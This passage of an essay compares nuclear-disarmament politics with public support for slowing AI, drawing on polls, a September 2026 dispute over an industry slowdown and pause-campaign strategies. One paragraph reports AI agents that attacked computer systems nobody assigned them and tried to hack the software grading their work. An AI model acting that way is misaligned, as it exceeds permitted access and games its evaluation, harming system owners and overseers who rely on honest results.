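The promise of safety did the most damage to the demand that Britain disarm unilaterally. This is the only case here where a study of individual voters links belief in nuclear weapons to lost votes, and Gallup's long series of polls on unilateral disarmament is consistent with that link. New Zealand shows that people will sometimes accept losing a nuclear guarantee, but New Zealanders had no enemy nearby and their government did not ask them to choose. In the American experiment, the ban treaty lost majority support when people read that the country needed nuclear weapons for protection.

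The promise of safety was much less effective against campaigns that would have kept the existing deterrent. Reagan's warnings about blackmail did not stop Americans from voting for the freeze, and European governments never persuaded most of their citizens to welcome cruise missiles. These campaigns lost, or had to wait, because governments could ignore public opinion on an issue that decided few votes. Campaigners could overcome people's fear of being defenceless by asking for less, but that did not give them a strong reason to vote for the campaign's candidates.

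## What benefits do people expect from AI, and do these weaken support for slowing it?

American politicians and AI companies say that AI will keep the United States ahead of China, make the country richer, and help people in their daily lives and work. Any one of these promises could make voters reluctant to slow AI down, even if they doubt the others. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had asked for a slowdown, staying ahead of China became the main argument against one.

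### A lead over China

President Donald Trump makes this promise forcefully, saying that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wants the United States to stay ahead of China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) lists Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, among those who have argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead.

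Some people who want to slow AI development also value the United States' lead in it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also says the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

Most voters have to take this positional benefit on trust, because they can't inspect the two countries' best models. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults from 22 to 28 June and found that three times as many said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, although many were unsure. Trump is therefore asking people to protect an American lead when many of them think China is ahead. This could weaken his argument, or it could make some voters want the United States to hurry.

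Competing with China also ranks fairly low among the things Americans want from AI policy. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did. Respondents could call every goal important, though, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up if two conflicted.

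### Economic growth

Trump prefers light regulation partly because he thinks AI is giving the American economy a large boost. Amodei expects AI to greatly speed up growth and to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Companies make even larger claims to investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, has described a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That is an estimate of the revenue a company would earn if it won every possible customer, so it is a poor guide to Anthropic's future revenue, and even less useful for judging how much the public will benefit.

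Investors have already bet heavily on these promises. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on AI, and calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. People with pensions or savings in shares therefore have a reason to fear a slowdown even if they never use AI, because they could lose money as soon as investors expected one, well before it delayed any new medicine.

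Most people in the AP-NORC poll rated growing the economy as highly important, so growth is probably a more popular argument against restraint than the race with China. But people who want growth may still doubt that they would share in it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job, and that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Someone in his position might lose their income even if the economy grew faster.

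More people expect AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, such as electricity and water, than a positive one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, in which 38 per cent expected a negative effect over the next ten years and 14 per cent expected a positive one. Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans, but in both parties more people expected harm than benefit. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 51 per cent of Americans thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7 per cent thought it would narrow it.

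### Usefulness in daily life and work

The third promise is the easiest for people to check, since they can try AI themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 what they had used it for. Fifty-one per cent had used it to research something they were curious about, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. About a quarter had used it for school or work projects, about a fifth for medical advice and 5 per cent for companionship. Twenty-seven per cent had never used it.

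Narrative Strategies, a public affairs firm, asked 1,033 registered voters in June 2026 how AI was affecting their lives. Forty-six per cent said it was making their lives better, but only 15 per cent said much better. Another 36 per cent said it made no real difference, and 11 per cent said it made their lives worse.

Expectations are gloomier. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent thought the opposite. The figures had hardly changed since March.

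The results of these two polls are compatible because Narrative Strategies asked voters about the AI they had now, while Quinnipiac asked all adults what AI would do to them. A person can be glad of a chatbot that explains a medical test and still expect future AI to take her job. She would keep the chatbot if AI development slowed.

### The September 2026 dispute

AI companies had been moving towards a slowdown for several months. In June, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier AI (Quartz, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing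 development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Amodei did ask on 12 September, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

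He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance.

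The second step needed help from Washington because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an exemption.

Amodei said he did not want to halt training or technical progress. He opened his essay with AI's benefits, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thought that one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who shared all his hopes for AI could support such a delay, since it would do much less harm than a catastrophe, but it would be a real loss for patients who might die during those years. In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so the choice is not simply between taking the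 benefits and refusing them.

Some of Amodei's main competitors backed him. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also agreed. Garekar also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as backers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had dismissed the risks as overblown and did not join them.

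Trump refused within two days. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he called Huang, who was on stage at a Los Angeles conference, and told the audience that the danger was a hoax. He also wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

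Sacks objected for a different reason. He suspected regulatory capture, meaning that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. If Anthropic found its own models frightening, he wrote, it could slow down without anyone's permission. This is a fair challenge to Amodei's sincerity, but it doesn't address the problem Amodei described. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to competitors that don't, and the frontier would then advance at much the same speed without it. Karpf, who favours regulation, also distrusted the proposal. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, and asked why its chief executive should help decide how fast everyone else could go.

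Trump's government would not accept a general slowdown that might help China, but it had already held back particular models for security reasons. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against cyberattacks. It had to use export-control law because the United States had no AI-specific safety law.

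### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China's government did not want a slowdown either. On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini (2026) explains in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that many in China saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Amodei had made this suspicion more plausible by repeating that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought it convenient that the call came just as Chinese models were catching up.

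Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments did set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also planned to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

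Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they made no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met again the following week in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

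Neither country had to weaken its position to accept these measures. A hotline and shared testing methods make an accident less likely while letting each side build as fast as before. A slowdown is harder to agree on because each government would need to know that the other was slowing too. Forlini quotes the policy analyst Paul Triolo saying that the two governments had yet to agree on which models should be tested, or how.

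### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Americans favoured restraint much more than their president did. In the AP-NORC poll, which began while Xi was still in Washington, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Democrats gained little from this, as 23 per cent trusted them more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

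Earlier polls also found more support for caution than for speed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025, and Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports one from January 2024. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 2025 Harris poll for Axios. None of the questions in the table mentioned China.

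| Pollster and date | What people were choosing between | For caution | For speed, or against the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 9% |
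| Verasight, summer 2025 | Whether to pause systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| Harris for Axios, 2025 | Getting AI right, even if progress is slower, or advancing rapidly | 77% | 23% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slowing down for safety, or speeding up for better lives and richer economies | 47% | 24% |

Some of these questions made caution easy to choose. Hardly anyone opposes getting a technology right, and the 2025 Verasight question attributed the proposed pause to "some experts" but included no argument against it. Support for slowing down was lowest in the one question that described AI's benefits, but even there people preferred it by almost two to one, with 29 per cent taking neither side. The benefits may have made some people hesitate without persuading them that faster was better. That question was also asked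 more than two years before the latest ones, so opinion may have changed.

Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do and offered four options. Thirty per cent chose the strictest, which was for companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, bringing the share who favoured some restraint to 77 per cent. The rest chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

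A poll for Politico that month found more support for a halt. Of the more than 2,000 adults surveyed, 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). A pause was supported by 58 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44 per cent of Trump voters, while 28 per cent of Harris voters and 40 per cent of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Trump's voters were thus almost evenly divided over his policy, with slightly more favouring a pause.

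In the same poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. At least 15 per cent of the public saw that possibility but did not support a pause, even if everyone who wanted a pause also saw it. Some of these people may have valued the benefits more, and others may have thought a pause would not work. Distrust of the companies does not seem to be the main reason they did not support one. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in Politico's poll only 26 per cent said the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

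### When the question mentions China

Support for restraint looks weaker when people have to consider falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents to the Politico poll were split over whether slowing down to reduce the risk was acceptable if the United States might fall behind as a result. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead. Slowing down is milder than an outright pause, so one would expect more people to accept it, as they did in the Quinnipiac poll. The prospect of falling behind probably accounts for some of the difference between the polls, but their questions also differed in other ways, so nobody can say how much.

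Change Research found more willingness to risk losing the lead to China when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when the question presented this as potentially ceding the lead. People may object less to "regulation" than to "slowing down", since they can hope that well-designed rules would make AI safer without delaying it much. The survey also took place five months before Trump made the race with China the centre of a public argument.

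Neither poll compared people who heard about China with similar people who did not. The closest thing to such a test is an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation. It asked people whether they wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for the fastest development rose from 19 to 33 per cent.

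That is a large change, but the design probably exaggerates it. Unlike the ban-treaty experiment, the survey had no separate comparison group. The same people answered twice, and some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the interviewer was testing. They also heard no argument on the other side. Even after thinking about China, two-thirds of them did not want development to go as fast as possible.

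People may also want to use a lead in AI to restrict the technology rather than to race. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for more caution, gave American voters that option in a poll reported by Time. Fifty per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option was attractive because it offered voters both the lead and safety, but it depended on the United States being able to impose restrictions on China.

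Fear of China can also affect support for an agreement. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of respondents, and 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. A voter who wants both countries to slow down may therefore oppose an agreement that lacks convincing checks. Amodei's third step does not solve this problem.

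### Opinion in other countries

Many people outside the United States also want AI to be managed carefully. GovAI, a research organisation, surveyed people in the United States and Europe, and 91 per cent agreed that AI "requires careful management". However, that statement is hard to disagree with and includes no trade-off. Both someone who wants a halt and someone who wants the fastest progress that good management allows can agree with it.

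Countries differ more in how beneficial people think AI is. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, if perceived benefits weaken support for restraint, it could be harder to persuade the Chinese public to accept a slowdown than to persuade Americans. Xi's government also has its own reasons to continue developing AI. George Chen, a consultant whom Forlini quotes, says Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power.

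### Do people who use AI resist slowing it?

If AI's daily usefulness greatly weakened support for slowing it, the people who use it most should be the least willing to slow it. The best test would compare heavy and light users in a single survey, adjusting for age, education and politics. The polls described here allow only rougher checks, which give little sign that users oppose slowing AI.

Two polls suggest that at least about half of Americans who have used AI think it is developing too fast. In March 2026, 73 per cent of Americans had used AI for something, and in September 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast. Even if all of the 27 per cent who had not used AI thought so, the other 37 per cent must have been users, which is about half of all users. The true share is probably higher, since some non-users must have been content with the pace or had no view. This calculation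 assumes that the two polls represent the same public. It also counts anyone who has used AI even once as a user, so it does not show what people who rely on AI for their work think.

Earlier research by AP-NORC found that young adults were leading AI adoption, yet in its September poll people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of development than people over 60. Young people may worry more for other reasons, such as having most of their careers ahead of them. But any reluctance to slow AI that comes from using it was not strong enough to make them less worried than people over 60.

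Use of AI has also spread without any obvious fall in support for caution. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had never used AI fell from 33 to 27 per cent, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17 to 27 per cent. Six months later, most people still wanted companies to slow down or stop. The employees who signed the July statement are an extreme case, since they work with the most capable models every day and many stand to make a great deal of money from them. They are also unusually well informed about the risks, and this knowledge may outweigh any attachment to the technology.

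## How far does the nuclear obstacle resemble the one facing AI restraint?

If using AI does little to make people oppose slowing it, the usefulness of today's chatbots may not be campaigners' main obstacle. It is also the AI benefit least like nuclear deterrence. A lead over China is much more like deterrence, because voters have to take it on trust and fear losing it to an enemy. The growth people hope for from future AI has no real counterpart in the nuclear case.

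### Comparing the benefits

Voters could believe in deterrence but never feel it working. A lead in AI is similar because an American does not feel safer when an American model overtakes a Chinese one, and may not even hear about it. AI tools are different because the user gets the translation or the working spreadsheet. Future growth from AI falls in between, since nobody has experienced it yet, but people who have watched chatbots improve for several years have some reason to expect more.

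Everyone in a country shares the protection of a nuclear deterrent. A lead in AI would also be a public good if it protected the country from cyberattacks or foreign pressure, though companies would collect much of the commercial gain. AI tools mostly benefit the people who use them. A new drug could help patients in every country, but economic growth would reach people unevenly. Cheaper freight, for example, would do little for a truck driver who had lost his job to automation.

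The United States loses its lead in AI if China catches up, even if American models are as good as ever. Two countries cannot both be ahead, but the United States and the Soviet Union could deter each other at the same time. Some other benefits of AI don't depend on who is ahead, since a chatbot works equally well for its user whatever China builds, and a cure still works if someone else discovers it.

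Weapons makers sold to a few governments, while AI companies sell to millions of people and have attracted a large share of the public's investments. Experts could have a financial interest in either technology. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became a model for later scientists who spoke out against weapons. But *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a review of a book on nuclear history, recounts that they first submitted a draft supporting the weapon that their *Scientific American* article opposed, and that they had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Their article could still have been right despite those contracts, and AI employees who warn about their own products could be right too.

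Voters can check an AI tool by using it, but they could have checked nuclear deterrence only by removing it and seeing what happened. Published tests give some idea of which country has the better AI models, but companies keep some models to themselves, and no test can show how much a lead would matter in a crisis. Promises of economic growth can in principle be checked, but only after someone has built the models that were supposed to deliver it.

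### What each kind of halt would take away

A halt would cost voters different things depending on whether their country stopped alone or its rivals stopped too.

| Benefit | What a one-sided halt would take away | What a mutual halt would take away |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | Under a freeze, little at first, but more if the rival built weapons that could destroy the existing ones. Under unilateral disarmament, everything except an ally's protection | Under a freeze, only new weapons. Both sides could still retaliate |
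| A lead in AI | The whole lead, once the rival caught up | The chance to get further ahead, and possibly the existing lead |
| AI tools already in use | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Future AI growth | Gains from better models built at home, though people might still benefit from foreign ones | Gains from better models anywhere, for as long as the halt lasted |

A mutual AI pause would reassure people who mainly fear falling behind, much as the nuclear freeze would have, because they would not have to worry about China overtaking the United States if China had stopped too. Whether the United States kept its lead would depend on the wording of the agreement. If both countries stopped training new models, the gap would stay roughly the same, which many in China suspect is what Americans want. If the agreement banned only models better than the best existing one, China could keep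 building until it drew level. The freeze raised a similar problem, and the Heritage Foundation complained that it would make an American disadvantage permanent. But each superpower could retaliate with the weapons it had, so neither needed to be ahead to keep its deterrent.

Neither kind of halt would directly remove the tools people use. A commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that pausing AI research would cause very little disruption, unlike the Covid lockdowns, which lost public support because they disrupted people's lives.

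This may be too optimistic. In *Press Play To Continue*, a critique of proposals for a pause, Leicht expects that a ban on building data centres would crash the AI market. In the discussion of a reply, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he adds that existing computers might be able to keep running current models, but that the industry's finances probably would not survive. Users could then face higher prices, or lose a service because its owner had gone bankrupt.

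A badly drafted law could also take tools away. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Someone could argue that the best models already in use meet that definition. If they do, the bill would make them illegal, and a new federal agency would supervise their destruction.

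Restraining AI would mean giving up future growth, which is the largest difference from the nuclear freeze. Nobody expected the next generation of missiles to lead to new medical treatments. If, to use invented numbers, better AI would raise a country's economic growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, a two-year pause would leave incomes about 2 per cent lower than without it, and a twenty-year pause about 18 per cent lower. Some patients would lose much more, because they would die before a treatment arrived.

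Making the halt mutual does not prevent the loss of AI's benefits and may make it worse. A country that stopped alone might still be able to buy medicines that foreign companies had developed with AI. If every country stopped, nobody would develop those medicines until the pause ended. AI campaigners can therefore reassure people who fear China by asking for a mutual halt, but they need a different answer for people hoping for a cure.

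### Could a mutual AI pause work like the freeze?

An AI pause would probably be harder to verify than a nuclear freeze. Supporters of the freeze could tolerate a little cheating, because a few hidden warheads would have added little to such large arsenals. A government that secretly trained one much better AI model might gain much more. Inspectors would also have more to look for, since satellite photographs of a large data centre cannot show whether researchers inside have found a way to get better results from the same chips.

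Campaigners reply that almost everyone who trains advanced models depends on the same few suppliers. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies paused, the whole industry would have to. *One year of PauseAI UK* also proposes enforcing a global pause through the chip supply chain, under an international AI safety agency.

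Chips, like plutonium under the freeze, would be a scarce material that inspectors could track. But companies use the same chips for ordinary computing, so inspectors would need to know what each data centre was doing. Stopping the supply of new chips would also leave the existing ones running and encourage China to make more of its own.

Leicht partly agrees with the campaigners, since he thinks developers' dependence on huge data centres makes them easy for governments to track. But he objects that a treaty would need almost every country to join. The freeze needed agreement between two governments, whereas a single country that refused to join an AI pause could attract the chips, money and researchers that others had turned away. That seems right for any country with enough electricity and access to chips, though building an industry there would still take years.

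Verifying a mutual halt matters more if a lead in AI could be decisive. *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (Moratto, 2026) argues that AI will not settle into a balance of power. Once both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, extra warheads gained them little. But a lead in AI might keep growing, because better models help build the next ones. A country that halted alone might then never catch up, and every government would have a strong reason to cheat on a mutual halt.

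Some American officials already talk as if a lead in AI will be decisive. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended racing for advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race "Manhattan Project 2".

The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let a country dominate the world. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, while Soviet influence over Eastern Europe grew. Churchill's remark that a great power with a monopoly on plutonium could dominate the world exaggerated what the American monopoly could achieve. However, an AI lead could be more useful than a nuclear monopoly, because a government could use it every day without destroying a city.

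AI companies also have more to lose than weapons makers did. Under the freeze, weapons makers could have kept repairing and replacing existing missiles, and many could have sold conventional weapons. Much of the value of AI companies depends on models they have not built yet. Their workers and investors outnumber the shipbuilders of Barrow and, like them, can lobby against a halt because they would lose money.

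But a limit on all companies could also suit some of them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to compete for the most capable model "may not be the best sales pitch". A company that expected its rivals to stop too could earn money from its existing models without paying to develop the next one. This may help explain why some industry leaders supported a slowdown in September 2026. They would have less reason to support a long pause, which would give cheaper competitors time to catch up.

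### What writers on AI campaigns learn from the nuclear record

Suleyman argues in *The Coming Wave* that nobody can hold back a technology with as many uses as AI. Harrison (2023) disputes this in *Efficacy of AI Activism* by looking at campaigns against technologies backed by powerful companies or governments. For each case, he estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the probability of the outcome. An estimate of 20 points means, for example, that an outcome with a 30 per cent chance without protests had a 50 per cent chance with them.

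| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of the protests' effect |
|---|---|
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 points |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 points |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 points |
| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 points |
| Germany phasing out nuclear power | 10–30 points |
| Europe's informal moratorium on genetically modified crops | 30–50 points |

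These are rough judgements. Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case and warned that he might have missed important facts. He had also taken part in AI protests. He chose cases where protests might have made a difference, so the list cannot show how often they fail. "Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze" is also a generous description, since Reagan changed his language and negotiated cuts but never accepted a freeze. Even so, the estimates are more cautious than the history in campaign material. Irreplaceable tells supporters that a million people filled Central Park and that Washington and Moscow then stepped back from the brink.

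Harrison's main lesson for AI is that "geopolitical incentives are not overriding", meaning that a government may give up a strategically valuable technology under public pressure. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991 and wanted to keep it temporarily, partly out of fear of Russia, but gave up the weapons by 1995. A protest movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov had already forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned there for 1989. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but abandoned the idea in 1968, after public opinion turned against it and the issue threatened to split the governing party.

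Both governments also had other reasons. Swedish leaders thought a small arsenal would do little to deter an attack and might draw the country into a war, and the United States gave Kazakhstan money and technical help to remove its weapons. Neither public had spent decades relying on those weapons for protection. The cases show that a weapon's strategic value doesn't always decide whether a government keeps it, but they are weak evidence that protesters can persuade people to give up something they believe keeps them safe.

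Commenting under *Efficacy of AI activism*, Harrison wrote that protests were more likely to raise awareness than to win a pause, because few influential politicians supported one. Campaigners have since gained some allies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, which would also pause advanced AI development until new federal rules are in place. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

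PauseAI accepts much of the argument that a country that pauses will fall behind. It says countries expect economic and strategic power from leading the race, so a single country is unlikely to pause alone and campaigners need an international pause. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, two of the group's leaders, lists "West pauses, China wins" among the ways the movement could fail. Their remedy is to ask for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause".

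Da Rui and Fournes also dispute that China is determined to race. They point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk and that China's 2025 safety framework added loss of control to the dangers it tracks. However, PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, although it is active in more than 15 countries. E.P. Thompson had a similar difficulty in 1980, because his plan for a nuclear-free Europe depended partly on people in communist Poland being able to campaign for it.

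Leicht thinks the campaigners will get a one-sided halt even though they are asking for a mutual one. A majority in Congress would probably have to include people worried about jobs, electricity bills and the power of technology companies, many of whom do not need a treaty to get what they want. Politicians facing an election could pass the domestic part and leave the difficult negotiations for later. Researchers and investment would then move abroad, possibly to countries with less democratic control over AI. His example is the bill to stop data centre construction that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced earlier in 2026. Some moderate Democrats quickly rejected it, calling it "idiocy" and "China First".

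*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that national security officials would strongly oppose a one-sided pause, and that the president would veto it or try to negotiate an international one. Leicht answers that this assumes a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress, and security officials strong enough to delay the pause but not to stop it. His answer is persuasive, because campaigners can't count on their opponents to fix a bill for them.

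They could fix it themselves by making the pause conditional on a rival's, as the freeze campaign did in its 1983 request to Congress. That condition made the freeze acceptable to people who distrusted Moscow. An AI bill could similarly delay an American pause until China had begun one that inspectors could check. The Sanders and Casar bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the summary does not make the American pause depend on either.

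Critics also object to the word "pause". Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compares AI campaigners with people who oppose new housing near their homes. These people usually say they want affordable, attractive houses that don't destroy wildlife habitats, which is harder to argue with than outright opposition to housing. Campaigners could likewise demand that companies prove new models are safe before releasing them. If nobody can yet prove this, the effect would be much like a pause, but voters could support it without saying they were against progress.

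The freeze is a partial counterexample, since it had a blunt name and won almost every vote held on it. Its opponents were also blunt, and Rothman repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of it as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

### Six strategies applied to AI

Campaigners can deny a benefit, replace it, leave it in place, override it on moral grounds, weigh it against the danger or change the subject. AI campaigners now use versions of all six, though some suit AI better than others.

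Campaigners for AI restraint can most plausibly deny a promised benefit when that benefit is a lead in the AI race. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that nobody will win the race in any sense that matters, because it will probably end in human extinction. If so, a country that halted alone would lose no lasting benefit, but it would be no safer unless others stopped too. Thompson similarly argued that cruise missiles endangered the people they were supposed to protect. Voters cannot easily check either claim. Denying that AI tools are useful is much less likely to persuade them, because almost half of American voters already say AI is making their lives better.

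AI campaigners who offer an alternative have an easier task than the anti-nuclear campaigners who proposed to defend West Germany with 300,000 infantry, because people already have many of the AI tools that the AI campaigners would keep. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Organisations as different as the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which also calls for humans to stay in charge of AI.

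A positive offer like this also addresses the complaint, made in a comment on *What happens after we stop AI*, that "Stop AI" promises voters only that things will get worse more slowly. But controllable tools might not produce the cures people hope for, or protect a country whose rival had built something far more powerful. The West German plan had a similar weakness, since infantry could not stop a nuclear missile.

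Some conservatives have tried to fill that gap by also holding China back. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports on Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI guardrails and calls its programme an "America First AI Policy". A voter could support both safety rules and export controls without giving up the American lead. But the more openly Americans use safety policy to stay ahead, the less reason China has to join a mutual halt.

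The freeze campaign let people keep what they already had, and this is the approach AI campaigners most want to copy. Lovely recounts that Randall Forsberg also kept her proposal simple because she thought most of the public avoided campaigns that involved technical arguments. An equivalent AI campaign would promise that everyone could keep the models they use. Amodei, who wants to slow development but not halt it, offers more by saying progress "will still seem fast". People would give up less future growth under his proposal than under a pause, but safety researchers would also have less time.

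The moral argument against nuclear weapons is harder to apply to AI. The Catholic bishops condemned deliberate attacks on civilians, but AI companies don't intend to kill anyone. The closest equivalent is the objection that they are risking other people's lives without asking them. Ocasio-Cortez made a broader moral case for the data centre bill, saying that Congress had a "moral obligation" to stop the expansion and that "we must choose humanity over profit" (quoted approvingly in vanden Heuvel, 2026). That may persuade people who think only companies benefit from AI. It is less convincing to a patient waiting for a treatment, who may see AI as good for humanity.

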